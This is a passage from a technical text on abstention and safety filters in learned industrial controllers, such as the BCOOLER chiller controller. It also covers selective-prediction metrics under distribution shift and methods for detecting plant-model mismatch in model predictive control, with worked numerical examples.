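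The share of fault reports that are correct also depends on how common faults are. Most of the simulated runs contained a fault. If only 1% of runs did, and a detector caught 80% of faults and falsely reported 6% of normal runs, only about 12% of its reports would be correct. Basora and colleagues therefore advise recalibrating the thresholds before using the system on real equipment, and retraining the models if the real data differ too much from the simulation.

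### Abstaining from actions

A controller that compares many possible actions can reject them one at a time and use the fallback only when none is left. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's use of this approach in its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted the effects of possible cooling actions, and the system discarded those in which it had low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system then checked it against its own. The second check is valuable because it doesn't rely on the networks' predictions.

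DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, adapted this design for commercial buildings as BCOOLER, the chiller controller that Luo and colleagues describe. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Ten networks predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER drops a combination if the average prediction for any of these readings, plus one standard deviation across the networks, breaks that reading's limit.

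Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. An action with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes, because 44.2 + 0.5 = 44.7. With a standard deviation of 1.0°F, the action fails because the sum is 45.2.

From the remaining actions, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding one standard deviation. In 5% of decisions it explores instead, still applying the filter on the constrained readings but choosing at random, with a preference for actions that have low predicted energy use and for which the networks' predictions differ.

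One standard deviation is a fairly lenient margin. If the ten predictions described the real uncertainty and it were Gaussian, the action that passed would have a 5% chance of breaking the limit. With an error cost of 100 and a fallback cost of 2, Chow's rule would reject that action and require a margin of about two standard deviations. Luo and colleagues could accept a looser rule because the buildings tolerated small violations. They had also found it very hard to establish what each violation should cost, and Chow's rule can't be applied exactly without those costs.

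### Handover and live tests

The rule-based controller runs the building by default, and BCOOLER takes over only when an operator switches it on. Control returns to the rule-based controller automatically if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount or has no action left to choose. Trane and the developers can disable BCOOLER manually at any time, and someone at Trane must then switch it back on. The data-centre system has similar rules, and Gamble and Gao add that it transfers control smoothly to avoid sudden changes in the plant.

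The list of actions can be empty because no action satisfies all of the building's limits, rather than because the networks are uncertain. Luo and colleagues sometimes found that the limits contradicted each other, and worked with Trane to correct or relax them. This is a sensible repair, but it means that a fall in handovers is poor evidence that the networks have improved.

The live tests lasted three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the chillers on alternate days. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar loads and outdoor temperatures. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the limits about as well as the rule-based controller.

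Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the tests, so it was a fairly strong baseline. However, the tests took place between the cool and warm seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment has little spare capacity. Luo and colleagues also didn't have time to test BCOOLER's components separately. The savings are therefore good evidence that the whole system works, including the engineers' close supervision, but only weak evidence that its rule for rejecting actions helps.

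Gamble and Gao report larger savings in the data centres, rising from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. Those figures compare the system with past performance instead of alternate days, so they may include the effects of other changes at the sites. NTT Data and Daikin planned to start testing in July 2026 a system that predicts the thermal state of servers and adjusts their cooling, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

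### When the networks agree and are wrong

BCOOLER's filter relies on the networks' predictions differing where the training data provide little evidence. But all ten networks have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data. If the data don't determine the correct prediction, all ten may make the same wrong one.

This can happen even in the running example. Its policy always applies u = −x, so the records can't separate the effect of the input from the effect of the temperature. The true model is 0.9·x + 0.5·u, but any model a·x + b·u with a − b = 0.4 fits the records equally well. Ordinary gradient training on these records can only change a and b by equal and opposite amounts. If both start near zero, they end near a = 0.2 and b = −0.2. The negative b wrongly implies that cooling warms the plant.

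If the temperature is 1 degree too high and the controller evaluates u = −2, the model predicts a deviation of 0.6 degrees, but the real plant would move to about −0.1. If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of ten such models will typically differ by only 0.007 degrees, a hundredth of their shared error, so a limit based on their disagreement would offer almost no protection.

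BCOOLER had a milder version of this problem. Its early networks, trained on less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, ignored the actions, which were nearly constant in those records. A network that ignores actions predicts the same reading for every candidate action, so the filter has no basis for preferring one.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the networks' inputs and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers should take more energy than running one at a low cooling load, and less at a high load. Early models' predictions didn't change at all in such tests. The team eventually combined a few dozen of these checks into one score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

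To improve the score, the team gave each group of predictions only the inputs that mattered to it, even though this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. Some effects, such as that of the condenser water pumps on energy use, were still missing from the predictions. The team then discarded the data from the rule-based controller and trained only on data that BCOOLER had collected while in control. There was about a tenth as much of this data, but it varied much more.

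The size of the search adds another risk. Ten networks give only a rough estimate of how much predictions vary between networks trained this way. If the true standard deviation for some action is 1.0°F, about one set of ten in 75 will have a standard deviation below 0.5°F by chance. That is rare for a single action, but BCOOLER searches up to 100,000 of them and picks the one that looks best, which favours actions whose energy use or uncertainty the networks have underestimated. A second check that uses different data or simple physics would help with both problems.

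### Recalibrating a sensor

Temperature sensors drift over time, and BCOOLER learned to compensate. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, where the 45°F limit applied. A chiller setpoint of 45°F therefore produced a main reading of 43°F. BCOOLER learned that it could raise the setpoint to 47°F and still meet the limit, which let the chiller do less work.

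If a technician then recalibrates the sensors so that they agree, the same setpoint produces a main reading of 47°F, two degrees over the limit. Either the chiller's sensor had been reading too high and the water now becomes warmer, or the main sensor had been reading too low and the water was already too warm. The filter is unlikely to stop the action, because all ten networks learned the old offset and will predict 45°F with high confidence.

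Daily retraining would correct this only slowly. If the networks have 30 days of data with the 2°F offset and weight all days equally, their learned offset would still average about 1.9°F after one day with the recalibrated sensors, and would take another 29 days to fall to 1°F. If the violation returns control to the rules, a system that trains only on its own data would stop learning about the new calibration.

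Maintenance staff should tell the controller's engineers before they recalibrate a sensor. The engineers can then keep the rule-based controller in charge while they correct the old records by the measured offset, retrain the networks, and check that the networks predict a main reading of 45°F for a 45°F setpoint.

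## Measuring selective prediction when the data have shifted

An abstention rule that worked on the calibration data can fail when conditions change, and the overall error rate may hardly show it. The usual measures are how often the system answers and how often those answers are wrong, and both depend on which cases are included.

### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Let aᵢ be 1 if the system accepts case i (its confidence is at or above the threshold) and 0 if it abstains. Let ℓᵢ be the loss, which for a classifier is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For N test cases,

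coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ

selective risk = Σᵢ ℓᵢaᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

generalised risk = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢaᵢ = coverage × selective risk.

Selective risk is the chance that an answer the operator receives is wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced generalised risk, which is the chance that any case, accepted or not, ends in an undetected error.

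Suppose engineers test a fault classifier on 800 cases from familiar conditions and 200 from a new regime, such as a new product grade.

| | Familiar | New regime | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 720 | 150 | 870 |
| Accepted and wrong | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| Coverage | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 40% | 7.7% |
| Generalised risk | 0.9% | 30% | 6.7% |

The last column describes neither regime, and it depends on the mix of cases the engineers chose when they assembled the test. If only 2% of the cases came from the new regime, the overall selective risk would be 1.6%, and the system would meet a 2% limit while getting 40% of its accepted answers in that regime wrong. In a month when 60% of cases came from the new regime, the same system's selective risk would be 23%.

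Each measure can also mislead within a single regime. Coverage doesn't count errors, and a system can keep its selective risk low by answering almost nothing. Generalised risk falls whenever the system abstains more, even if its answers are no better. If the classifier accepted only 15 of the new cases and got 6 of them wrong, its generalised risk on the new cases would drop from 30% to 3%, but 40% of the answers an operator received would be wrong.

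The number of errors can be the wrong loss. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy often fails as a measure when some classes are rare, as faults are in most plants. If faults make up 1% of cases, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but misses every fault. For a transition model or a controller, the loss ℓ could be the size of the prediction error or the number of degrees over a limit.

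### Areas under the curves

Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Its area, AURC, summarises all thresholds in one number. If the cases are sorted from most to least confident and Eₖ is the number of errors among the first k, then

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Eₖ/k.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random. A plant runs at one threshold, so thresholds that nobody would use may contribute much of the area.

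AURC also gives confident errors a very large weight, because an error at the top of the list raises Eₖ/k when k is still small. Among 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. Traub and colleagues therefore proposed AUGRC, the area under the curve of generalised risk, which divides by N throughout:

AUGRC = (1/N) Σₖ Eₖ/N.

Here the error in first place counts only twice as much as the one in the middle.

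This difference can change which classifier scores better. Suppose two classifiers each answer 20 cases. The first makes two errors, in its most confident and least confident answers. The second makes three, in its 9th, 10th and 11th most confident answers. The first has fewer errors and a slightly better ranking (a right answer outranks a wrong one 50% of the time, against 47%). Lower scores are better on both metrics, and the first classifier has the better AUGRC (0.053 against 0.083) but the worse AURC (0.18 against 0.12).

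Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on real photographs, where a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images were mostly responsible for the worse AURC. Maintenance logs contain wrong labels too, and a single mistaken entry could noticeably change a diagnosis system's AURC. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

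For large samples and a loss of 0 or 1, AUGRC depends on just two quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy without abstention and AUROC is here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. AUGRC is the better choice for comparing scores before anyone has set a threshold. Once there is one, selective risk and coverage at that threshold are more useful, and an engineer who will accept only the surest 20% of answers has good reason to care most about confident errors.

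### The gap to the best possible curve

Abstention can withhold a classifier's wrong answers but cannot correct them, so the classifier's accuracy without abstention, a, limits its selective accuracy. The best possible ordering puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one, which gives a selective accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the shortfall from this curve the selective classification gap.

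To compute the gap between the fault classifier's selective risk and that of the best possible ordering, the engineers also need the errors among the rejected cases. If the classifier would have been wrong on 33 of the 80 rejected familiar cases and 30 of the 50 rejected new ones, its accuracy without abstention is 95% in familiar conditions and 55% in the new regime. At the same coverage, the best ordering would have had no errors in familiar conditions and a selective risk of 27% in the new regime, so the gaps are 1 and 13 percentage points, respectively. Rejecting cases at random would have given selective risks of 5% and 45%. The confidence score therefore achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over random rejection in familiar conditions but only 27% in the new regime.

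Rabanser and Papernot measured how the gap changes under shift on three datasets. The first, "two moons", is an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, which they sheared, rotated by 30 degrees or moved sideways. The second, CIFAR-10-C, contains everyday photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at increasing severity. The third, Camelyon17, is a cancer detection task with tissue images from a hospital system absent from training. The gap widened as the shift grew, and they conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy inputs.

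The curves support a warning, but the gap can widen because the classifier is less accurate, even if the score ranks cases no worse. With random rejection at 50% coverage, the gap is 5 points for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 30 points for one with 70%, although the ranking is equally useless in both. A comparison with random rejection, as in the example above, separates the effect of lower accuracy from that of worse ranking.

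Rescaling the confidence after a shift doesn't change the accuracy-coverage curve if the cases stay in the same order, although it can make an existing threshold suit the new data better. Improving the curve requires a score that orders the cases differently, for example by averaging several networks or using the classifier's internal features.

### Results on shifted images

Heng and Soh attempt a better ordering with likelihood-ratio selectors, which compare an input's distance from correctly classified examples with its distance from misclassified ones. The table gives AURC in per cent for three image classifiers. "Combined" means a likelihood-ratio score plus the gap between the two highest raw class scores.

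| Classifier and score | Familiar photographs | With sketches added | With corrupted images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, softmax confidence | 9.1 | 12.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP, combined | 4.0 | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| EVA, softmax confidence | 3.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| EVA, combined | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-50, softmax confidence | 9.7 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, combined | 8.3 | 24.1 | 21.9 |

The combined score was clearly better for CLIP and EVA, two large modern models. For ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, the combined score had a small advantage, and plain softmax confidence did better on the sketches. Even where the combined score was better, its AURC rose sharply when shifted images were added.

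These are covariate shifts, in which the pictures look different but show the same categories of object. In a semantic shift, the categories are new, like a fault missing from the catalogue, so every accepted answer is wrong. For CLIP, the combined score had an average AURC of 8.3% over four collections of images from new categories, against 11.6% for softmax confidence. For EVA, the likelihood-ratio score did as well alone as in combination, with an AURC of about 5.7% either way, against 8.2% for softmax confidence.

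The shifted test sets all mix familiar images with shifted ones, so these figures have the same weakness as the last column of the fault classifier's table. A score can do well by ranking photographs above sketches, even if it doesn't separate the sketches the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. Such a score is useful while familiar cases are still arriving, but much less useful in a plant that has moved entirely into a new regime.

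### A frozen threshold in medicine

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) reports both areas and then applies a frozen rule to shifted data. An ensemble of five networks recommends a biopsy, recommends no biopsy, or refers the image to a radiologist. On 5,000 images from the original collection, softmax confidence was the best of three scores on both areas (AURC 0.031, AUGRC 0.023), and disagreement between the networks was the worst (0.045 and 0.030). The researchers had chosen disagreement as the main score in advance because that was the hypothesis they wanted to test.

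They report the areas only for the original collection. For a second collection of 614 images, they kept the thresholds fixed and counted the outcomes. The table is calculated from those counts, for the rule designed to let 80% of images past the disagreement check. A later check also refers images with intermediate probabilities. An error means recommending a biopsy for a benign nodule or not recommending one for a malignant nodule.

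| | Original collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 69% | 37% |
| Selective risk | 4.7% | 36.6% |
| Generalised risk | 3.2% | 13.5% |

The system abstained far more often on the shifted images, as it should, but the answers it did give were much worse than on the original images. A stricter rule, designed to let 50% past the check, cut coverage to 16%. Under this rule, generalised risk was 3.6%, nearly as low as on the original images, but 22% of the recommendations the system made were wrong.

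Part of the deterioration comes from a change in the mix of patients, because 71% of the original nodules were malignant but only 38% of the new ones were. If the system had treated benign and malignant nodules exactly as before, the share of its biopsy recommendations that were correct would have fallen from 95% to about 83%. It actually fell to 62%, so the changed mix explains a little over a third of the drop.

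Most of the evidence in this section comes from images and medicine, and none of the tests involved feedback. The results are good evidence that abstention can fail under shift, but they give little idea of how large the failure would be in a chiller or a mill.

### Guarantees under arbitrary shift

No method can guarantee both few errors and few abstentions when the new data may be anything at all. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove what is still possible if the learner also has unlabelled examples of the new data. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. With high probability, their method keeps the sum

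(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it accepts and gets wrong)

below a small number ε. The second term is the generalised risk on the new data.

The Rejectron method trains a classifier, then searches for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees on many of the new examples. It rejects inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

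Suppose a bearing is faulty whenever its vibration exceeds some fixed but unknown limit. The training data contain healthy bearings up to 3 mm/s and faulty ones from 7 mm/s, and the classifier sets the limit at 5 mm/s. If many new readings lie near 4 mm/s, Rejectron rejects them, because another classifier with a limit of 3.5 mm/s fits the training data equally well but labels those readings faulty instead of healthy. Rejectron can accept a reading of 10 mm/s, even if no training example was that high, because 10 mm/s is above every limit that fits the training data. An ordinary novelty detector might well reject that reading.

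The further the data have moved, the more the method may abstain. The share of Q that it rejects is at most the share of P that it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 20% of operation moves to a completely new regime and the rest stays the same, the distance is 0.2, and the method may reject that 20% plus a few familiar cases. If all operation moves to a completely new regime, the distance is 1 and the method may reject everything.

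The method also needs more training data than an ordinary learner whose data don't shift. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of classifier is. With d = 10, an ε of 1% requires about 100,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary learner. Large neural networks have such a high d that the bound would usually be useless. If even the best classifier of the chosen type is wrong in 1% of cases, no method can guarantee a sum much below the order of 10%.

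The guarantee requires the correct answer for each input to stay the same, which is the more serious limitation for a plant. After a sensor recalibration or an equipment change, the same reading can call for a different answer, and the guarantee no longer applies.

In a later theory, testable learning with distribution shift, the learner tests the whole batch of new data. It then either returns a classifier with guaranteed low error on the batch or declines the batch, and it must rarely decline when the data have not shifted. This avoids needless abstention in normal conditions, but data from one new regime can make the learner decline the whole batch, including data from familiar conditions.

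### Outcomes that nobody observes

All these measures require knowing which accepted answers were wrong, and in a working plant that information is often missing. When a diagnosis system abstains, an inspector looks at the machine and finds the right answer, but perhaps nobody looks when the system confidently reports "healthy". A controller has the opposite problem, because the plant carries out the accepted actions and nobody learns what the rejected ones would have done.

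Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine it with covariate shift and show how to estimate the risk in a new setting from partly labelled old data. In the simplest version, each case with a known outcome gets the weight

p_new(x) / (p_old(x)·π(x)),

where p_old and p_new are the densities of such cases in the old and new settings and π(x) is the chance that someone observed the outcome.

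In the example, suppose inspectors check a random 10% of the accepted familiar cases and 50% of the accepted new ones. They find 1 error in 72 familiar cases and 30 errors in 75 new ones. The raw error rate is 31/147, or 21%. Counting each checked familiar case ten times and each new one twice gives 70 errors among 870 accepted cases, or 8.0%, close to the true 7.7%. If the engineers expect the new regime to make up 40% of cases next summer instead of 20%, they also multiply the weights of the new cases by 2 and those of the familiar cases by 0.75, which raises the estimate to 15%.

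The calculation assumes that the right answer for a given input doesn't change, and that the chance that a case is checked depends only on recorded variables. The second assumption fails if an inspector also checks machines that sound odd and nobody records the sound. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being checked.

A controller's filter breaks this last condition. If it always rejects a certain action, π is zero for that action and no weighting can recover the outcome. Random exploration in BCOOLER, the chiller controller of the previous section, doesn't help, because the exploratory actions pass through the same filter. A filter that is far too strict can therefore look perfect in the plant's records, which don't show any energy that the rejected actions would have saved. Engineers can try some rejected actions in a simulator, or on the plant under supervision if they have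 independent reasons to think them safe, but the results apply only to the actions they try.

### Abstaining changes the next input

An offline test replays recorded cases and checks whether the system would have accepted each one. But in a control loop, abstaining switches to a different controller, so the states that follow differ from those in the record.

In the running example, the learned policy shrinks a deviation to 40% of its size at each step. Suppose the system hands over to a fallback whenever the deviation exceeds 0.5 degrees, and the fallback applies u = −0.2·x, which shrinks the deviation to only 80% of its size at each step. A disturbance pushes the temperature up by 2 degrees. Ignoring noise, the data recorded under the learned policy show deviations of 2, 0.8 and 0.32, so an offline test counts two abstentions. In the real loop, the fallback produces deviations of 2, 1.6,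 1.28, 1.02, 0.82, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.42, so the system abstains seven times. With one such disturbance every 20 steps, coverage is 90% in the offline test but 65% in the plant.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. A more aggressive fallback, u = −1.6·x, would reduce the deviation to 0.2 in one step, giving 95% coverage.

An offline risk-coverage curve takes every point from the same ranked list of cases. In a closed loop, each threshold leads to different states and so produces a different list, so engineers have to rerun the loop for each threshold they want to compare. Errors in the loop are also not independent, because they can compound. If the plant settles in a state that the classifier misclassifies, the same error recurs at every step.

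### A test that reports each regime

The following procedure keeps a new regime from disappearing into an average:

1. Before looking at any results, divide operation into regimes using physical variables, such as load, outdoor temperature, product grade and time since cleaning. Keep some regimes entirely out of training, calibration and the choice of threshold.
2. Freeze the model, the score and the threshold. If the team changes any of them after seeing the results, it needs new test data.
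3. For each regime, report the number of cases, the number accepted and the number accepted and wrong, together with coverage, selective risk and generalised risk. Where the answers are known, also report the errors among rejected cases.
4. Count separate episodes as well as readings, because consecutive readings are not independent. Even 30 independent accepted cases without an error still allow a true selective risk of nearly 10% (with 95% confidence).
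5. In each regime, compare the result with random rejection at the same coverage, with the best possible ordering, and with the fallback's own performance on the same cases. Sadib and colleagues had no radiologists' assessments of the referred images, so their study can't show whether referral led to better decisions.
6. Run the complete loop in simulation, including the fallback, once for each threshold and regime and with several random seeds. Measure the loss over the whole run, and compare it with runs in which the fallback is always in charge. For faults that begin partway through a run, compare scores at matched times.
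7. Report the worst regime first. If an overall figure is needed, weight the regimes by how often the plant is expected to be in each, and give the weights.

Coverage in each regime also matters for contracts, because a supplier paid on selective risk alone has an incentive to make the system abstain in every difficult condition. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. If a system has low coverage in one regime but performs well on the few cases it accepts there, that is a reason to ask why it is abstaining.

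## Checking the controller's model against the running plant

An MPC system chooses the plant's inputs by predicting their effects, so it controls well only if its model is accurate enough. Engineers usually fit, or identify, the model when they commission the controller, by moving the inputs and recording the plant's response. Plant-model mismatch is any difference between this model and the plant's real behaviour. Some mismatch exists from the first day, and it grows as heat exchangers foul, catalysts lose activity and operators move the plant to new conditions.

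Re-identifying the model requires new tests, which disturb production. *A Novel Plant-Model Mismatch Estimation Method for Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Baldea and colleagues, 2015) reports that companies generally update a model only once poor control is causing serious losses. Process engineers have therefore looked for ways to detect mismatch between model and plant earlier, using routine operating data.

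### A wrong model or a new disturbance

With a linear model, the residual is

e = Δ·u + v,

where u is the input, Δ is the error in the model's response to that input, and v is everything else that moves the measurement, including disturbances and noise. Either term can make the residual large. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) takes two events in the Tennessee Eastman process as test cases. In one, the reactor's cooling water arrives at a different temperature. The controller compensates by moving a valve, and the plant still responds to the valve as before. In the other, the plant loses one of its feeds, which substantially changes how its inputs and outputs are related. A new model would help only in the second case.

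MPC software tends to make model error hard to distinguish from a real disturbance. It usually adds an estimated disturbance to its predictions, so that the plant returns to its setpoint even when the model is wrong. *Handling plant-model mismatch in Koopman Lyapunov-based model predictive control* (2020) demonstrates this on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, using a model learned from data. Concentration and temperature reached their setpoints with the estimate, but settled well away from them without it. This is good for production, but it records every model error as a disturbance. Plotting the estimate against the inputs doesn't show which of the two is present, because the controller moves the inputs in response to the estimate.

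### How long the evidence takes to build up

Suppose the actuator in the running example weakens, so that b falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while the model still has 0.5. The residual is now −0.2·u plus noise. The loop keeps 60% of each deviation per step instead of 40%, so the variance of u is 0.01/(1 − 0.6²) = 0.0156. The variance of the residual becomes

0.2² × 0.0156 + 0.01 = 0.0106,

which is only about 6% more than before. A variance estimated from N independent values has a relative standard error of √(2/N), so this rise takes roughly 4,600 steps to reach three standard errors.

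As in the earlier example with b = 0.25, the link between the residual and the preceding input is a better clue. Their correlation is zero for the healthy plant, and after the fault it is

−0.2 × 0.0156 / √(0.0156 × 0.0106) ≈ −0.24.

The correlation's standard error is about 1/√N, so the correlation reaches three standard errors in roughly 150 steps. It reaches that threshold sooner than the extra variance does because it is nearly proportional to the error in b, while the extra variance depends on the square of that error. The table also includes the variance of the temperature itself, allowing for the similarity of successive readings.

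| Quantity | Change after the fault | Time to reach three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the residual | +6% | 4,600 steps (16 days) |
| Variance of the temperature | +31% | 250 steps (21 hours) |
| Correlation of residual and input | 0 to −0.24 | 150 steps (13 hours) |

The correlation reveals a mismatch without showing whether a or b has changed. A plant with a = 1.1 and b = 0.5 would produce exactly the same temperatures and inputs as the one with the weak actuator. The difference would matter as soon as somebody switched the controller off, because deviations would then grow by 10% per step in the first plant and shrink by 10% in the second. (If a and b rose or fell by the same amount, the correlation would stay at zero, and the change would leave no trace in routine data.)

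The calculation also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. Suppose the plant is healthy but disturbances have begun to persist, so that each random push is followed by 20% of itself one step later, 12% after two steps, 7% after three, and so on. The controller reacts to the first push while the rest is still arriving, which makes the residual correlate with the input. With these percentages, the temperatures and inputs again match those of the weak actuator exactly, so no test on these records could distinguish the two cases, however long the records were.

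A setpoint change can distinguish a weak actuator from a lingering disturbance, because the operator's decision doesn't depend on the disturbance. After the 2-degree setpoint change described earlier, the average residual is 0.4 degrees with the weak actuator, but zero with the lingering disturbance and a correct model. The setpoint change still doesn't allow a and b to be estimated separately, because the policy applies u = −x throughout.

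### Finding the wrong part of a larger model

Real MPC systems have several inputs, and the controller moves them together. A residual caused by one input therefore correlates with the others too. Badwe, Shah and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, remove these side effects as follows:

1. Choose a period with plenty of setpoint changes.
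2. Estimate how each input responds to the setpoints, and keep only that part of it. Disturbances don't affect this part.
3. Subtract from it whatever the other inputs can predict.
4. Subtract from the residual whatever those other inputs can predict.
5. Correlate the two remainders. A correlation clearly different from zero points to an error in the model of how that input affects that output.

The test used a simulated plant with three active inputs and three outputs, and a day of one-minute data. The model understated the effect of the first input on two outputs by 50%. The partial correlations for these two links were 0.38 and 0.40, and all the others were below 0.08 in magnitude. Ordinary correlation would have pointed to the wrong input, because the residual for both outputs correlated most strongly (about −0.9) with the third input, whose model was correct.

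Badwe and colleagues also analysed 2,000 data points from a unit that removes sulphur from kerosene at a Suncor Energy plant in Alberta, where MPC had been performing badly. Ordinary correlations pointed to possible errors in many parts of the model, while partial correlations narrowed these to two. Another group, which included two of the same researchers, re-identified the model from the same data and found large errors in the same two places, including gains with the wrong sign. The agreement is fairly strong evidence that these parts of the model were wrong, because the two methods work differently, although a problem with the data could have affected both. This result deserves extra weight because it comes from a real plant, whereas the next methods were tested in simulations.

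### Matching the variability

Wang and colleagues estimate the mismatch from autocovariances, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself, or another signal, some steps later. An engineer who knows the controller's equations can calculate the autocovariances that any assumed mismatch would produce, then search for the mismatch that best fits the measured ones. In the running example, successive temperatures have a correlation of 0.4 when the plant is healthy and 0.6 after the fault. If the engineer knows that u = −x and trusts a = 0.9, solving 0.9 − b = 0.6 gives b = 0.3.

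The lingering disturbance would also produce a correlation of 0.6, so the answer depends on what the engineer assumes about disturbances. Wang and colleagues also assume that the same limits stay in force throughout, because an MPC responds differently when it reaches another limit. They aim to catch mismatch while it is moderate and before it costs money, when this assumption is more likely to hold. *Data-driven plant-model mismatch estimation for dynamic matrix control systems* (Xu, Simkoff and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to dynamic matrix control, a form of MPC used in industry.

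### Plant-model ratios on a grinding mill

A third method divides the plant's response by the model's response at each frequency. Mittermaier, le Roux and Craig (2025), in *Model-plant mismatch diagnosis using plant model ratios for a grinding mill circuit*, tested it on a simulated ore-grinding mill. At the lowest frequency, a ratio of 1.2 means the plant's long-run response, or gain, is 20% stronger than the model's. Changes in the ratio across frequencies indicate errors in the model's response speed and delay. To keep disturbances out of the estimate, the method uses only the part of each output that correlates with the setpoints.

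The table shows the gain errors that Mittermaier and colleagues introduced and the method's estimates of them, first with gain errors alone and then with errors in speed and delay as well.

| Link in the model | True gain error | Estimate, gain errors only | Estimate, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone feed flow to particle size | −31% | −31% | −94% |
| Ore feed to particle size | −14% | −14% | +19% |
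| Sump water to particle size | −31% | −31% | −56% |
| Cyclone feed flow to mill load | +65% | +65% | +102% |
| Ore feed to mill load | +11% | +11% | +16% |
| Sump water to mill load | +16% | +16% | +38% |

The last column is the realistic one, because wear rarely changes only the gain. Most of its estimates are far off, and one has the wrong sign. Mittermaier and colleagues attribute this to the mill's mix of fast and slow responses, which filters out some of the information the method needs.

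The method still detected reversed responses. A mill's throughput and power use rise as it fills, reach a peak and then fall, so harder or coarser ore can push the mill past the peak and reverse the effect of an input. When Mittermaier and colleagues reversed two of the nine responses, the phase of the ratio showed both reversals, even with all the other errors present. A reversal is probably the most valuable error to detect, since a controller with the wrong sign pushes the plant further from its setpoint. However, they got these results by switching all three setpoints rapidly and at random, which few operators would allow during production.

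### Comparing newly fitted models

*Support Vector Machine Approach for Model-Plant Mismatch Detection* (Lu, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs no setpoint changes. It fits a new model to the latest two hours of data, moving the window forward by five minutes each time. Without setpoint changes the data vary little, so the fitted models are imprecise, and comparing one of them directly with the controller's model would cause false alarms. The method therefore trains a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary around normal examples, on models fitted during a period of good operation. It raises an alarm when at least 95% of the models from the last two hours fall outside the boundary. A second classifier does the same for models of the noise.

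The simulation covered 15 hours of a paper machine running at a constant setpoint. The character of the noise changed after seven hours, and the plant's gain doubled after 11 hours. Only the noise classifier reacted to the first change, and the plant classifier reacted to the second. Under the 95% rule, an alarm comes nearly two hours after the first abnormal model, which is acceptable for wear but slow for a sudden fault.

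This seems to contradict the running example, where a disturbance could imitate the fault perfectly, but the paper machine has a long delay. Its paper takes about 85 seconds to respond to an input, so for the first 85 seconds after a disturbance arrives, the records show its effect without the controller's reaction. If the noise has a simple enough form, the rest of it can be inferred from those 85 seconds. It also helps if an MPC keeps reaching and leaving its limits, because the inputs it chooses are then no longer a fixed function of the measurements. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if the delay is short or the controller is too simple, and both are true of the running example. A small gain also makes a real change harder to detect, because the uncertainty of each fitted model can then hide it.

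The four methods differ in what an engineer must have before using them:

| Method | Setpoint changes | Knowledge of the controller | Plant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Needed | None | Linear |
| Autocovariance matching | Not needed | Its equations and active limits | Linear |
| Plant-model ratio | Needed, fast and varied | None | Linear, simple response with a delay |
| One-class classifier | Not needed | Must be complex enough | Linear, delay roughly known |

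### When a wrong model controls well enough

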